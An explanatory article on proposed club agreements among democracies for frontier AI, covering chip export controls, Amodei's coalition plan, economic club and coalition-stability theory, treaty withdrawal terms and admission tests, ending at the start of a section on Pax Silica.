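# Club agreements among democracies on frontier AI: admission, sharing among members and restrictions on outsiders

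## What a club agreement on frontier AI is

A club agreement on frontier AI is an agreement among a limited group of states that gives members certain benefits and lets them deny those benefits to outsiders. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In most proposals, the benefits are advanced AI chips (the processors that train and run such models), the machines that make those chips, and sometimes the models themselves. In return, the members, usually democracies, accept common rules, for instance on how to test a model before release or who may buy a chip.

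No full agreement of this kind exists. Governments have put parts of one in place, such as the US-led Pax Silica coalition and the US licensing rules for chips, but the complete design still appears only in papers and essays by researchers and AI executives.

### Treaties, deals and alliances that are not clubs

A universal treaty is open to every state, including rivals. The usual example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose inspections are carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that AI needs institutions of that breadth. A small group can also include rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led jointly by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training until development can continue safely. China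 has to be a member because the coalition is meant to restrain both countries, whereas a club of democracies usually aims to keep China behind.

A bilateral deal binds only its two parties. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States form separate government-to-government partnerships with Brazil and India, each tailored to the country, in the hope of drawing both closer (CNAS, 2025). These partnerships would not create obligations between Brazil and India.

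A plurilateral agreement has more than two members but not all states, and it may be open to outsiders. Suppose ten governments agree on a method for testing models and publish it. An eleventh can use the method without joining, so the agreement is plurilateral but not a club.

Members of a military alliance promise to defend each other, but a club agreement need not include that promise. In practice the two can overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), for example, wanted the United States to use AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom, to enlist both allies as frontier AI partners.

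### Why chips can be withheld and published weights cannot

A benefit is excludable if whoever supplies it can keep others from using it. A group of states is a club only if the benefits it supplies are excludable, since otherwise outsiders could enjoy them without joining.

Chips are highly excludable. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, comes from physical hardware that someone must make, ship and install, and a government can intervene at each step. Governments do this mostly through export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology reach a foreign country or person. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contrasts compute in this respect with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which the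 board cites, treats compute as a place where governments can intervene.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights and people in many countries download them, neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies. If a company instead keeps the weights on its own servers, it can sell access to the model over the internet and cut off a customer within hours, as long as nobody steals the weights.

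The contrast is real, but supplier governments do not always manage to withhold access to AI chips, or even want to. *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview page by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors was smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. US rules also generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing power in data centres abroad, according to Epoch AI's smuggling study. Since January 2026, the US government has considered licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under a rule that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates could allow up to a million chips.

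Controlling chips still has some effect after a model's weights are published, because a country with too few chips to run the model for millions of people can make only limited use of it.

### The supply chain, step by step

A frontier model reaches its user through a chain of industries, and most of them sit in very few places.

1. **Chip design.** This step belongs mainly to American firms. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.
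2. **Chipmaking equipment.** Factories need machines that print circuits on silicon, etch them and inspect the result. The main suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. These firms also earn a lot in China: the three American ones took nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, as KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports.
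3. **Fabrication.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It also does the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts among the critical inputs. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate that memory; closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned industry map and so a rough guide only, gives them about 88% of the market.
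4. **Data centre.** Operators install the chips by the thousand. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.
5. **Trained model.** Here two countries remain. On Poleg's chart, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute that went into training frontier models.
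6. **User.** Users are everywhere. They reach a model over the internet, on terms that the developer sets, or they download its weights where the developer has published them.

Estimates of each country's share of AI compute depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of October 2026 puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. An older Epoch AI count, of large chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%; *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* has the same two figures and adds 5% for the European Union. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according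 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. The difference between location and ownership matters to a club because the government of the country where a data centre stands can seize it, while the owner's government can order the owner to switch it off.

By any of these counts, the United States alone has most of the world's compute, so a club without it would start with only a small fraction. The United States needs other members to make restrictions hold. American chip designers depend on a factory in Taiwan, which depends on Dutch and Japanese machines, and any one of these suppliers could undo a restriction by selling to the country the others had cut off. Nearly all the proposals rest on the fact that the supply chain's bottlenecks outside China are in places on good terms with Washington, and that no single place controls the whole chain.

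This version of the chain may be too narrow. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, starts further back, with raw materials and energy, and continues past the model to communication networks and devices. It argues that the usual focus on chips and models makes the United States look stronger than it is and hides the layers where China is strong. The trade insurer Atradius likewise lists China and Hong Kong among the largest exporters of the wider class of goods that AI depends on, which includes much ordinary computing hardware. States outside a club therefore also have goods they could withhold from its members.

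### Amodei's coalition

The fullest recent proposal from an AI executive takes up a few paragraphs of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei calls on democracies to form a global coalition around AI. His premise is that AI may soon be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation, so a state three years behind could be helpless against one in front. He also fears that powerful AI could make autocratic repression permanent. The coalition has six parts. Amodei does not sort them by excludability, but the sorting in the last column below follows from the definition of a club.

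| Part | What members would do | Can they keep it from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other; deny both to adversaries | Yes, by export licence |
| Risks | Make rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks compatible; track misuse together | Mostly no: an attack that never happens is good for outsiders too |
| Benefits | Use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's gains, for example by harmonising drug approval | In part |
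| Mutual defence | Produce cyberdefences, drones and classified compute; share AI-driven intelligence | Yes |
| Rejection of repression | Refuse AI-powered tyranny and adopt civil-liberties safeguards at home | Not a benefit but a condition of entry |
| Macroeconomic cooperation | Coordinate support for economies where AI displaces workers | Mostly no |

The first row combines two policies that a government could adopt separately. One is internal openness, which means removing barriers among members to trading chips, using models, and exchanging research or test results. The other is denial, which means restricting outsiders' access. Amodei wants both, and he wants denial to be tighter than it is now. He calls for the United States to expand its controls on chips and equipment, backs two pending bills in Congress (MATCH and OVERWATCH), and asks allied democracies to consider similar measures.

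The risk row also refers to specific rules. Domestically, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could then block a model that failed. The coalition would extend these rules across borders, so that a company faced compatible standards in each member state.

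Amodei would admit members in stages, starting with ideologically aligned democracies, which he expects to join readily, and then adding less aligned countries that are willing to meet the standards in exchange for the benefits of membership. Each round is supposed to make the next one easier by making membership "more and more attractive" and staying out less so. Ideally, the whole world would join. If it did not, the democracies would at least be in the strongest position to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed out.

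Amodei names no founding members and gives no voting rule, no test of what counts as a democracy, and no procedure for expelling a state that stops being one. He says that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to adopt common export controls and limits on surveillance. He does not make access to the models themselves a separate part of the agreement, though it may be what a government without a frontier developer would want most.

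Amodei also has money at stake. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the week of the essay. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a bloc with compatible rules would be an easier market to serve than a dozen countries with different ones. Anthropic itself also argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they will keep their lead in compute unless they squander it. Part of the plan could hurt the company, since mandatory testing would let a government block its products. Given the conflict of interest, it makes sense to check the factual claims against other sources, and those about chips hold up reasonably well. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and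 finds that US export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the current models. In October 2020, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, proposed a standing group of technologically advanced democracies in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*. Martijn Rasser called the group the "T-12" when he introduced Fontaine at a CNAS event that month. A CNAS report from October 2020 listed core members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. These plans covered technology policy in general, and AI was only one part of them.

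The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* then raised the persistent objection that a club of ten or twelve rich democracies leaves out Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, the countries whose choices would help or hinder China in their regions.

By late 2024 the discussion had narrowed to frontier AI. On December 4 Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with allies to secure an advantage for democracies in frontier AI. Nine days later the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), which set out the options and described one as a "small club of U.S. allies". This club would certainly include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States. It would probably include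 Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea because of their place in the supply chain, and perhaps other advanced democracies. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Winter-Levy compared the club with two rival strategies, without endorsing the club. He called them diffusion (sell American AI widely and fast, before Chinese firms fill the gap) and leverage (bargain country by country, trading chips for concessions). Supporters of the club argue against diffusion that a host government could steal weights from a data centre on its soil or seize the building, and that every new AI power makes it harder to keep development at a careful pace. Supporters of diffusion answer that customers the United States turns away will help to build a competing industry. They say that British bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly made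 British firms lose their markets.

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will have its effects. If it transforms military power within a few years, even a short lead is worth large sacrifices, and a club that gains one makes sense. If AI spreads slowly through whole economies, as electricity did, how widely a country uses it matters more, and the club loses customers for little benefit. Winter-Levy noted that the case for a club also depends on China lacking spare chips to supply the countries left out. Huawei's output in 2026 suggests that China still lacks them, though he warned that this might not last.

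Carnegie returned to the subject on June 8, 2026, this time with a recommendation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a short time in which they could pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Amodei's essay appeared the same month. A fairly small group has been refining this idea for six years, and the people Amodei thanks for comments on drafts include Fontaine, Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, who also co-wrote the December 4 paper.

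Over those years the proposals have given different answers to the three questions that any design must settle: who is in, what members share, and what they deny to which outsiders. The 2020 CNAS list leaves out Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, and Winter-Levy's description does not name it either. In 2020 members were mainly to share a common position on technology policy, whereas Amodei's members would share chips, chipmaking equipment and parts of their defence. Amodei writes in one sentence of denying the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition and in another of denying it to "adversaries". Both wordings cover China, but they imply very different policies towards India or Brazil.

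## Why a state would join, stay or leave

Amodei expects his coalition to grow by itself, because each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. Economists have studied when groups grow this way and when they break up, mostly using the examples of swimming pools, cartels and climate treaties. Their work supports his expectation only if outsiders lack a good alternative and members can rely on the club's promises, which are fairly demanding conditions.

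### How many members a club should have

The economic theory of clubs begins with Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). At the time, economists divided goods into private ones, such as a haircut, and public ones, which everybody can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Buchanan studied the goods in between, which are best shared among a limited number of people. Fraser and Hollander, in *On Membership in Clubs*, describe these goods as "shared, but excludable, facilities prone to congestion".

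Buchanan's example is a swimming pool. A household may value a pool at less than it costs, so it never builds one alone. Sharing lowers the cost per household but makes the pool more crowded. The best number of members is the one at which adding another household would save each existing member as much in dues as they would lose from the extra crowding.

Suppose the pool costs $900 a year and each household that uses it makes it one dollar less pleasant for every member. With N members, each bears 900/N dollars in dues and N dollars in crowding, and the total is lowest at N = 30. A thirty-first household would cut the others' dues by 97 cents each but add a dollar's worth of crowding for each of them.

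Buchanan solves for the size of the pool and its membership together. Essential Scholars (2023) explains in an introduction to his work that different goods have different best sizes and sharing groups, which is an argument for dividing government into several levels.

The things shared under Amodei's plan differ in how much one member's use leaves for the others, which is an argument against putting them all under a single membership. When chip factories are running at capacity, a chip sold to a new member is one that the old members do not get. Another state can use a published method for testing models without taking anything from the rest. The best group for sharing chips may therefore be small, and the best group for sharing test methods very large. Secret test results fall somewhere between, because each additional reader could leak them.

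Buchanan added in a footnote that his theory covers only people who decide whether to join based on the costs and benefits of the good itself, not those who join for camaraderie. This restriction is awkward for a club of democracies because a government might join largely to stay close to Washington or to be seen with the other members. The calculations below leave out such motives unless someone puts a value on them.

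### The joining condition

A state that weighs costs and benefits will join when

B − C ≥ O − P

B is the benefit of membership. C is the cost of compliance, including sales the state's firms give up and rules the state would not otherwise have adopted. O is the outside option, or what the state can obtain without joining, including chips and models from other suppliers. P is any penalty that members impose on states that stay out. If members stop selling chips to an outsider, the loss can count as a lower O or a higher P, but not both.

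The numbers in this table are an illustration and do not measure any real country.

| Situation | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 10, cost 4, outside option 5 | 6 | 5 | Joins |
| A rival supplier raises the outside option to 7 | 6 | 7 | Joins only if the penalty is at least 1 |
| Outside option 5 again, but members may lose access with probability q | 10(1 − q) − 4 | 5 | Joins only if q is at most 0.1 |

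The last row assumes that a member bears the full cost of compliance even if it later loses access, because it has already changed its laws and turned customers away. A one-in-ten chance of being cut off is then enough to cancel the advantage of joining. The June 2026 dispute over allied access to American models gave governments reason to consider that risk.

A second supplier makes the risk of losing access easier to bear. Suppose a member that loses access can still get a benefit of 5 from another supplier. Its expected benefit becomes 10(1 − q) + 5q, and it can now accept a q of up to 0.2. A club that forbids its members to keep a second supplier therefore has to be more reliable than one that allows it. This is a problem for a club meant partly to stop members from buying from China.

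Promising more benefits does not fully solve the problem either. If the benefit B rises from 10 to 12, the highest probability of cut-off q that the state can tolerate rises from 0.1 to 0.25, but the state also has more to lose if it is cut off. A supplier that wants members may do better by making access harder to revoke.

### When a club holds together and when it unravels

The joining condition applies to one state, with every other state's choice held fixed. A club has to satisfy it for all members at once, and the benefit of membership usually depends on how many members there are.

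Economists call a club internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. If in(n) is what a member receives in a club of n states, and out(n) is what an outsider receives when such a club exists, the first condition is in(n) ≥ out(n − 1) and the second is out(n) ≥ in(n + 1). Tulkens (2014), in *Internal vs core coalitional stability*, traces internal stability to the theory of oligopoly, where the question was whether a firm would leave a cartel. Carlo Carraro, Domenico Siniscalco and Scott Barrett brought it into the study of environmental treaties in 1992.

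In a second example, also with invented numbers, each member gains 2 for every state in the club, including itself, or 2n in a club of n states. Complying with the club's rules reduces this gain by 4, and a state outside the club gets 5.

- In a club of four, each member gets 8 − 4 = 4. That is less than 5, so one leaves. The remaining three get only 2 each, and they leave too.
- In a club of five, each member gets 10 − 4 = 6, and nobody wants to go. A sixth state would get 8 by joining, so the club also grows.

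This is the momentum Amodei hopes for, and it exists only above the tipping point, which can also move. If a rival supplier raises the outside option to 7, the club of five breaks up, and a club now needs six members to last.

Near the threshold, a state's decision depends on what it expects other states to do. A fifth state would get 6 instead of 5 by joining the club of four, but only if the four are still members when it joins. Founders can avoid this problem with an agreement that takes effect only after five states have ratified it, so that no state has to comply while the club is too small.

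A public good reverses the effect of size. Outsiders benefit too, so the temptation to leave grows with the membership. A climate treaty among identical countries is an example. Each ton of emissions avoided anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and avoiding *a* tons costs *a*²/2, so a country acting alone avoids 1 ton. In a treaty of *m* countries, each member counts the benefit to the others as well and avoids *m* tons. Ignoring the actions of countries that are outside the treaty in both cases, a member's net benefit is *m*²/2. If it leaves, the others still avoid *m* − 1 tons each, and its net benefit is (*m* − 1)² + 1/2.

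| Members | A member who stays gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |

All countries benefit as the treaty grows, but when it has four or more members, each member gains more by leaving than by staying. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) uses the term "small coalition paradox" for the general tendency of coalitions for public goods to have either few members or weak obligations when there are no penalties. He finds that ten identical countries would form five separate pairs, with a carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level.

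Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves for a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. The limit depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to two hundred or more.

A state's decision to leave also depends heavily on what it expects the other members to do. Internal stability assumes that they keep cooperating without it. Parkash Chander and Tulkens developed a rival test, core stability, from cooperative game theory. In their version, the others stop cooperating with each other, so leaving is far less attractive because the leaver can no longer benefit from their cooperation. In the illustration above, that pessimistic expectation is correct for the club of five, since the remaining four would break up.

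### What Nordhaus found

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked whether penalties could overcome the small coalition paradox. In his proposed club, every member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. Members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, which were either single countries, such as China and India, or groups, such as the European Union and tropical Africa. He combined four target carbon prices with eleven tariff rates (each whole percentage from 0 to 10%), which gave 44 versions of the club. For each version, a program started with some set of members, then repeatedly picked a random group of regions and switched each one into or out of the club. It kept the switch if every region in the group gained. A club counted as stable when no group could gain by switching together. This test is stricter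 than internal and external stability, where states move one at a time.

| Target price per ton of CO2 | Without a tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | No region joins | All join at about 2% or more |
| $25 | No region joins | Six stay out at 1%; all join at about 2% or more |
| $50 | No region joins | About three members, in shifting combinations, at 2%; over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
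| $100 | No region joins | Never all of them, even at 10%; about four members, in shifting combinations, at 9% |

Six of the 44 versions had no stable membership. In these, the program kept cycling among clubs of similar size, as each outbid the one before. Nordhaus also started the model from the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and gave them no penalties to use. In all of these runs, cooperation collapsed completely.

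His example of the United States illustrates the joining condition, assuming a target price of $25 and that the other high-income countries have joined. If the United States joined, it would spend $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions and avoid $10.7 billion a year of climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If it stayed out, it would spend $0.3 billion a year and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage thanks to other countries' efforts, a net gain of $7.0 billion, which is $8.2 billion a year better than joining.

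A 4% tariff reverses this. The United States would lose 15.6 in trade if it stayed out and gain 36.7 if it joined, because it could charge the tariff on the countries still outside. Joining is better by 44.1.

About 70% of the 52.3 swing from −8.2 to +44.1 comes from the right to charge tariffs on others, and the other 15.6 comes from escaping the penalty. Small tariffs of this kind tend to benefit the country that charges them at other countries' expense, so members of Nordhaus's club profit from punishing outsiders. He treats that as a central strength of the design.

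The $100 row is at least as important for AI, because it shows that a tariff that brings in every region when the obligation is modest brings in hardly any when it is heavy. At medium tariff rates, the world average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one, because so many regions would rather pay the penalty. A frontier AI club that demands export bans, mandatory model tests and civil-liberties safeguards together could likewise end up with less of each than a club that demands only one or two of them.

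Regions also differed in how readily they joined. Across the versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and the European Union in 83%, but India in only 53% and South Africa in 45%. The regions that joined most often had low compliance costs and traded a lot. By the same reasoning, an AI club should most easily recruit states that buy many American chips and sell little to China. It should have more trouble recruiting the states that supply chipmaking equipment, which it needs most, because they sell a great deal to China.

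Nordhaus presents this as an extended example to clarify the problem, and he warns that tying climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. His simulations show that penalties can work if governments respond to incentives as the model assumes, but he deliberately leaves out ideology, short-sightedness and mistakes.

### Where AI differs from climate

Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: members have something like a public good to share, each of them gains from the arrangement, they can exclude or penalise outsiders without losing much themselves, and none of them wants to leave. A frontier AI club can exclude outsiders more easily than a climate club, and that alone removes much of the free-riding. Its members can refuse to ship chips to outsiders, while a climate club cannot keep outsiders from benefiting from a cooler planet.

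Members can still free-ride on one another, though. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all refuse to sell advanced machines to China, every member enjoys the resulting security, whether or not its own firms gave up any sales. Each supplier would like the other two to hold back while its own firms keep selling. The refusal is a public good among the members, so the small coalition paradox applies. But there are few suppliers, and Barrett's result leaves the most room for cooperation when numbers are small.

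A more serious difference is that a tariff brings in money, whereas an export ban costs the country imposing it sales. If the United States gained nothing from penalising others in Nordhaus's example, joining would still beat staying out, by −$1.2 billion a year against −$8.6 billion, but the margin would shrink from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion. If enforcing the penalty cost it more than $7.4 billion a year, it would do better to stay out. The three large American toolmakers sold more than twice that much in China in fiscal 2025. Sales are not profits, and the climate figures are in 2011 dollars, but lost exports could plainly be large enough to matter.

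Members of an AI club also have to divide what they share. Nordhaus rules out payments between members because they make coalitions unstable. In his example, three regions split a surplus of 300 by majority vote. They agree on 100 each, but two of them then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can always overturn the latest division. If chips were scarce, a majority of members would have the same incentive to vote themselves a larger share. The club could avoid this by letting members buy chips at the market price instead of allocating them, though richer members would then get most of the chips.

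Exclusion can also improve the outside option. In Nordhaus's model, a country that stays out pays the tariff and nothing else changes. But a country that cannot buy American chips has a reason to build its own or finance someone who will, and every other excluded country is a potential customer for those chips. A high penalty (P) today can therefore raise the value of the outside option (O) in a few years. If O rises from 5 to 7 and then to 8, the penalty needed rises from nothing to 1 and then to 2, so members have to keep increasing it to maintain the incentive to join.

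How much this matters depends on how quickly outsiders respond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a coalition that would include China. It grants that outsiders could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power through better algorithms, but expects this to take a state with little compute many years. It adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that cannot replace them loses ground. This argument is reasonable when applied to a small outsider acting alone, but weaker for a club of democracies that excludes China. China already makes chips, although Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

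The climate model also assumes that each country considers only its own welfare. With military technology, a government also considers whether a deal would make it weaker relative to another state. The state in the first example gains 1 by joining. If its membership is worth 3 to the strongest member, that member gains 2 more than the state does. If the state counts each point of that difference as a loss of half a point, its net gain is zero. If it cares any more than that about its relative position, it stays out, even though joining would make it richer.

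Concern for relative power can also hold a club together. Members who mainly want to stay ahead of China may accept lost sales that would make no sense commercially, and may need no other reward for enforcing an export ban. A state outside an AI club might only become weaker, so it would view the club differently from the outsiders in Nordhaus's climate model. Those countries prefer the club to no agreement, provided the tariff is not too high, because they benefit from other countries' emissions cuts.

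A state outside the club could respond by joining or founding another. Nordhaus excludes that possibility by having regions choose between one club and none, which seems natural for the climate and reduces the number of combinations to 32,768. With AI, China could lead a second group, and a state such as Indonesia would have the option of joining that group instead.

The United States, the largest member, could stay in an AI club and still license chip sales to outsiders, as its case-by-case policy on Nvidia's H200 already permits for China. The climate model excludes this possibility because it assumes that a country is either in or out and that members do as they have agreed. Each sale makes membership worth less to everyone else. In the extreme case, an outsider can buy everything that members receive, so staying out is worth 10 and joining is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Members would then need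 a penalty of 4, equal to the full cost of compliance, to bring it in.

Other members would struggle to punish this. They depend on American chips, and if the Netherlands withheld its machines in protest, its own largest company would lose sales. Nordhaus argues that penalties among members of a coalition "punish the punishers", which is why he wanted a penalty from outside the climate problem. The allies still have some leverage over Washington as long as the American government values its restrictions on China more than the sales, because it needs Dutch and Japanese help to make those restrictions work.

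### Notice periods and expiry dates

A state that doubts the club's promises will be more willing to join if it can leave later. But the easier it is to leave, the less the other members can rely on that state. Withdrawal clauses and expiry dates are compromises between these two concerns.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) works through the compromise for an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. The agreement aims to slow development and is not a club of democracies, but its exit problem is similar because states must decide today on obligations whose value may look quite different in two years.

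Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the cap. If members cannot agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. During the term, a member may withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on how long a data centre takes to build. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips to catch up with the members and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gives notice when building begins is free to respond by the time the outsider is ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 agreements that Finke cites, 28% had notice periods of that length or shorter.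 If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Nobody can dispute whether a fixed term has ended. But developers who expect the cap to lapse can prepare for its end, and anyone who wants to influence the decision on renewal knows when to lobby. A club that shares chips would have a related problem, because a member that expects no renewal has little reason to give up export sales in the final year.

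Earlier treaties have varied widely in their terms for duration and withdrawal. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia ran for ten years, with one extension of up to five, and allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its members for about fourteen years and then required two years' notice. The Paris Agreement let members leave only after three years, with a further year's notice.

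The record of treaty withdrawals is not encouraging for a club that depends on one large member. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice under the Paris Agreement. Japan ended the naval treaty. A state can also stop complying without leaving, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START, alleging American violations. Members may disagree about whether an exit was valid, as many still do about North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But no state has left the treaties that protect the ozone layer, although they allow withdrawal.

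Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if all the other parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also release a state, but only in narrow circumstances. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify, but suggests that one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have.

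For a club that shares technology, the notice period should bind the supplier as well as the member. If the United States had to give a year's warning before it ended a member's access, the member could use the year to find another source. In the first illustration, a state with a fallback worth 5 could accept twice the risk of a cut-off. Suppliers would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and the value of the promised notice would depend on how that exception was worded.

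When a member leaves, its access to a model on a company's servers can end that day, but chips already installed in its data centres keep working. MIRI's proposed agreement would require a withdrawing state to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition may still act against it afterwards if it races towards superintelligence. A club of democracies could adopt a milder rule that requires a departing member to return or switch off what it received. This rule would bind other members more than the United States, because Washington could order American owners to switch off many of the chips in a departing member's data centres, and no other member could do the same to the United States.

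## Who is admitted, and what Pax Silica members have promised

A club that cannot easily recover its technology from a departing member has good reason to choose members carefully. Proposals and existing groups use four admission tests: democratic government, security alignment, a needed place in the supply chain, and compliance with a stated standard. Each would admit a quite different set of states. Pax Silica, the coalition on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest governments have come to setting up such a club, but its declarations contain no admission test.

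### Four ways to choose members

Amodei would begin with democracies, as the 2020 CNAS plan did. The reasoning is that a democratic government is less likely to use shared AI against its own people and more likely to want the same rules as the other members.

The main attempt to apply such a values test to AI was the Global Partnership on AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020 to support research and practical projects on responsible AI. The founders committed to developing AI in line with human rights and "shared democratic values", as set out in the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The United States hesitated at first because it feared extra regulation, but joined partly to counter China.

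A test based on declared values admits any state willing to declare them. The Partnership's founders included Singapore, where one party has governed since independence. Türkiye joined in 2022, although Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed it as Not Free. The Partnership also had nothing to withhold from outsiders, because its working groups published their reports for anyone to read. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's own AI work. Because a state lost almost nothing by staying out, the Partnership's history is little evidence of whether democracies could hold together a club that kept valuable benefits for its members.

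Instead of letting states declare themselves democracies, a club could use an outside index of democracy, but it would have to choose the index and the cut-off, and decide what happens when a member's score falls. Even with a perfect measure of democracy, the club would admit some states with nothing to contribute and exclude some suppliers that its members need.

Winter-Levy's small club starts with countries aligned with Washington on security, namely its four closest intelligence partners. These countries already have rules for handling each other's secrets, which would help if members exchanged model weights or confidential test results. A formal alliance is not enough for admission, since the club leaves out Türkiye, a NATO member. An alliance also doesn't settle commercial disputes. The Netherlands, another NATO member, still has to weigh ASML's sales in China against American requests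 to stop them. Alignment also varies with the governments in office, while a data centre or chip factory stays where it is for decades.

The third test is whether the supply chain depends on the candidate state. It comes closest to what the State Department does in practice. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States looks for each partner's comparative advantage, from minerals and chip factories to logistics and talent. This test admits the states whose refusal to cooperate would do the most damage. But the chain is so long that nearly every country has some place in it, and a supplier that knows it is indispensable can refuse conditions that a less important state would have to accept. China would also pass easily, so this cannot be the only test.

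A club could instead admit any state that meets a stated standard, whatever its form of government. In Nordhaus's climate club, a country belongs if it charges the minimum carbon price. Amodei would use a standard for the less aligned countries that join after the first democracies, and one proposal would admit states whose safety regulation an outside body has certified. Outsiders would know what they have to do to join, but somebody must write the standard and inspect compliance, and a government that passed at admission can relax its rules a year later. Companies are already preparing for such tests. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced an assurance framework for Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Pax Silica's declarations contain no such demands. For a company like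 G42, the practical conditions come from US chip licences.

### How Pax Silica grew

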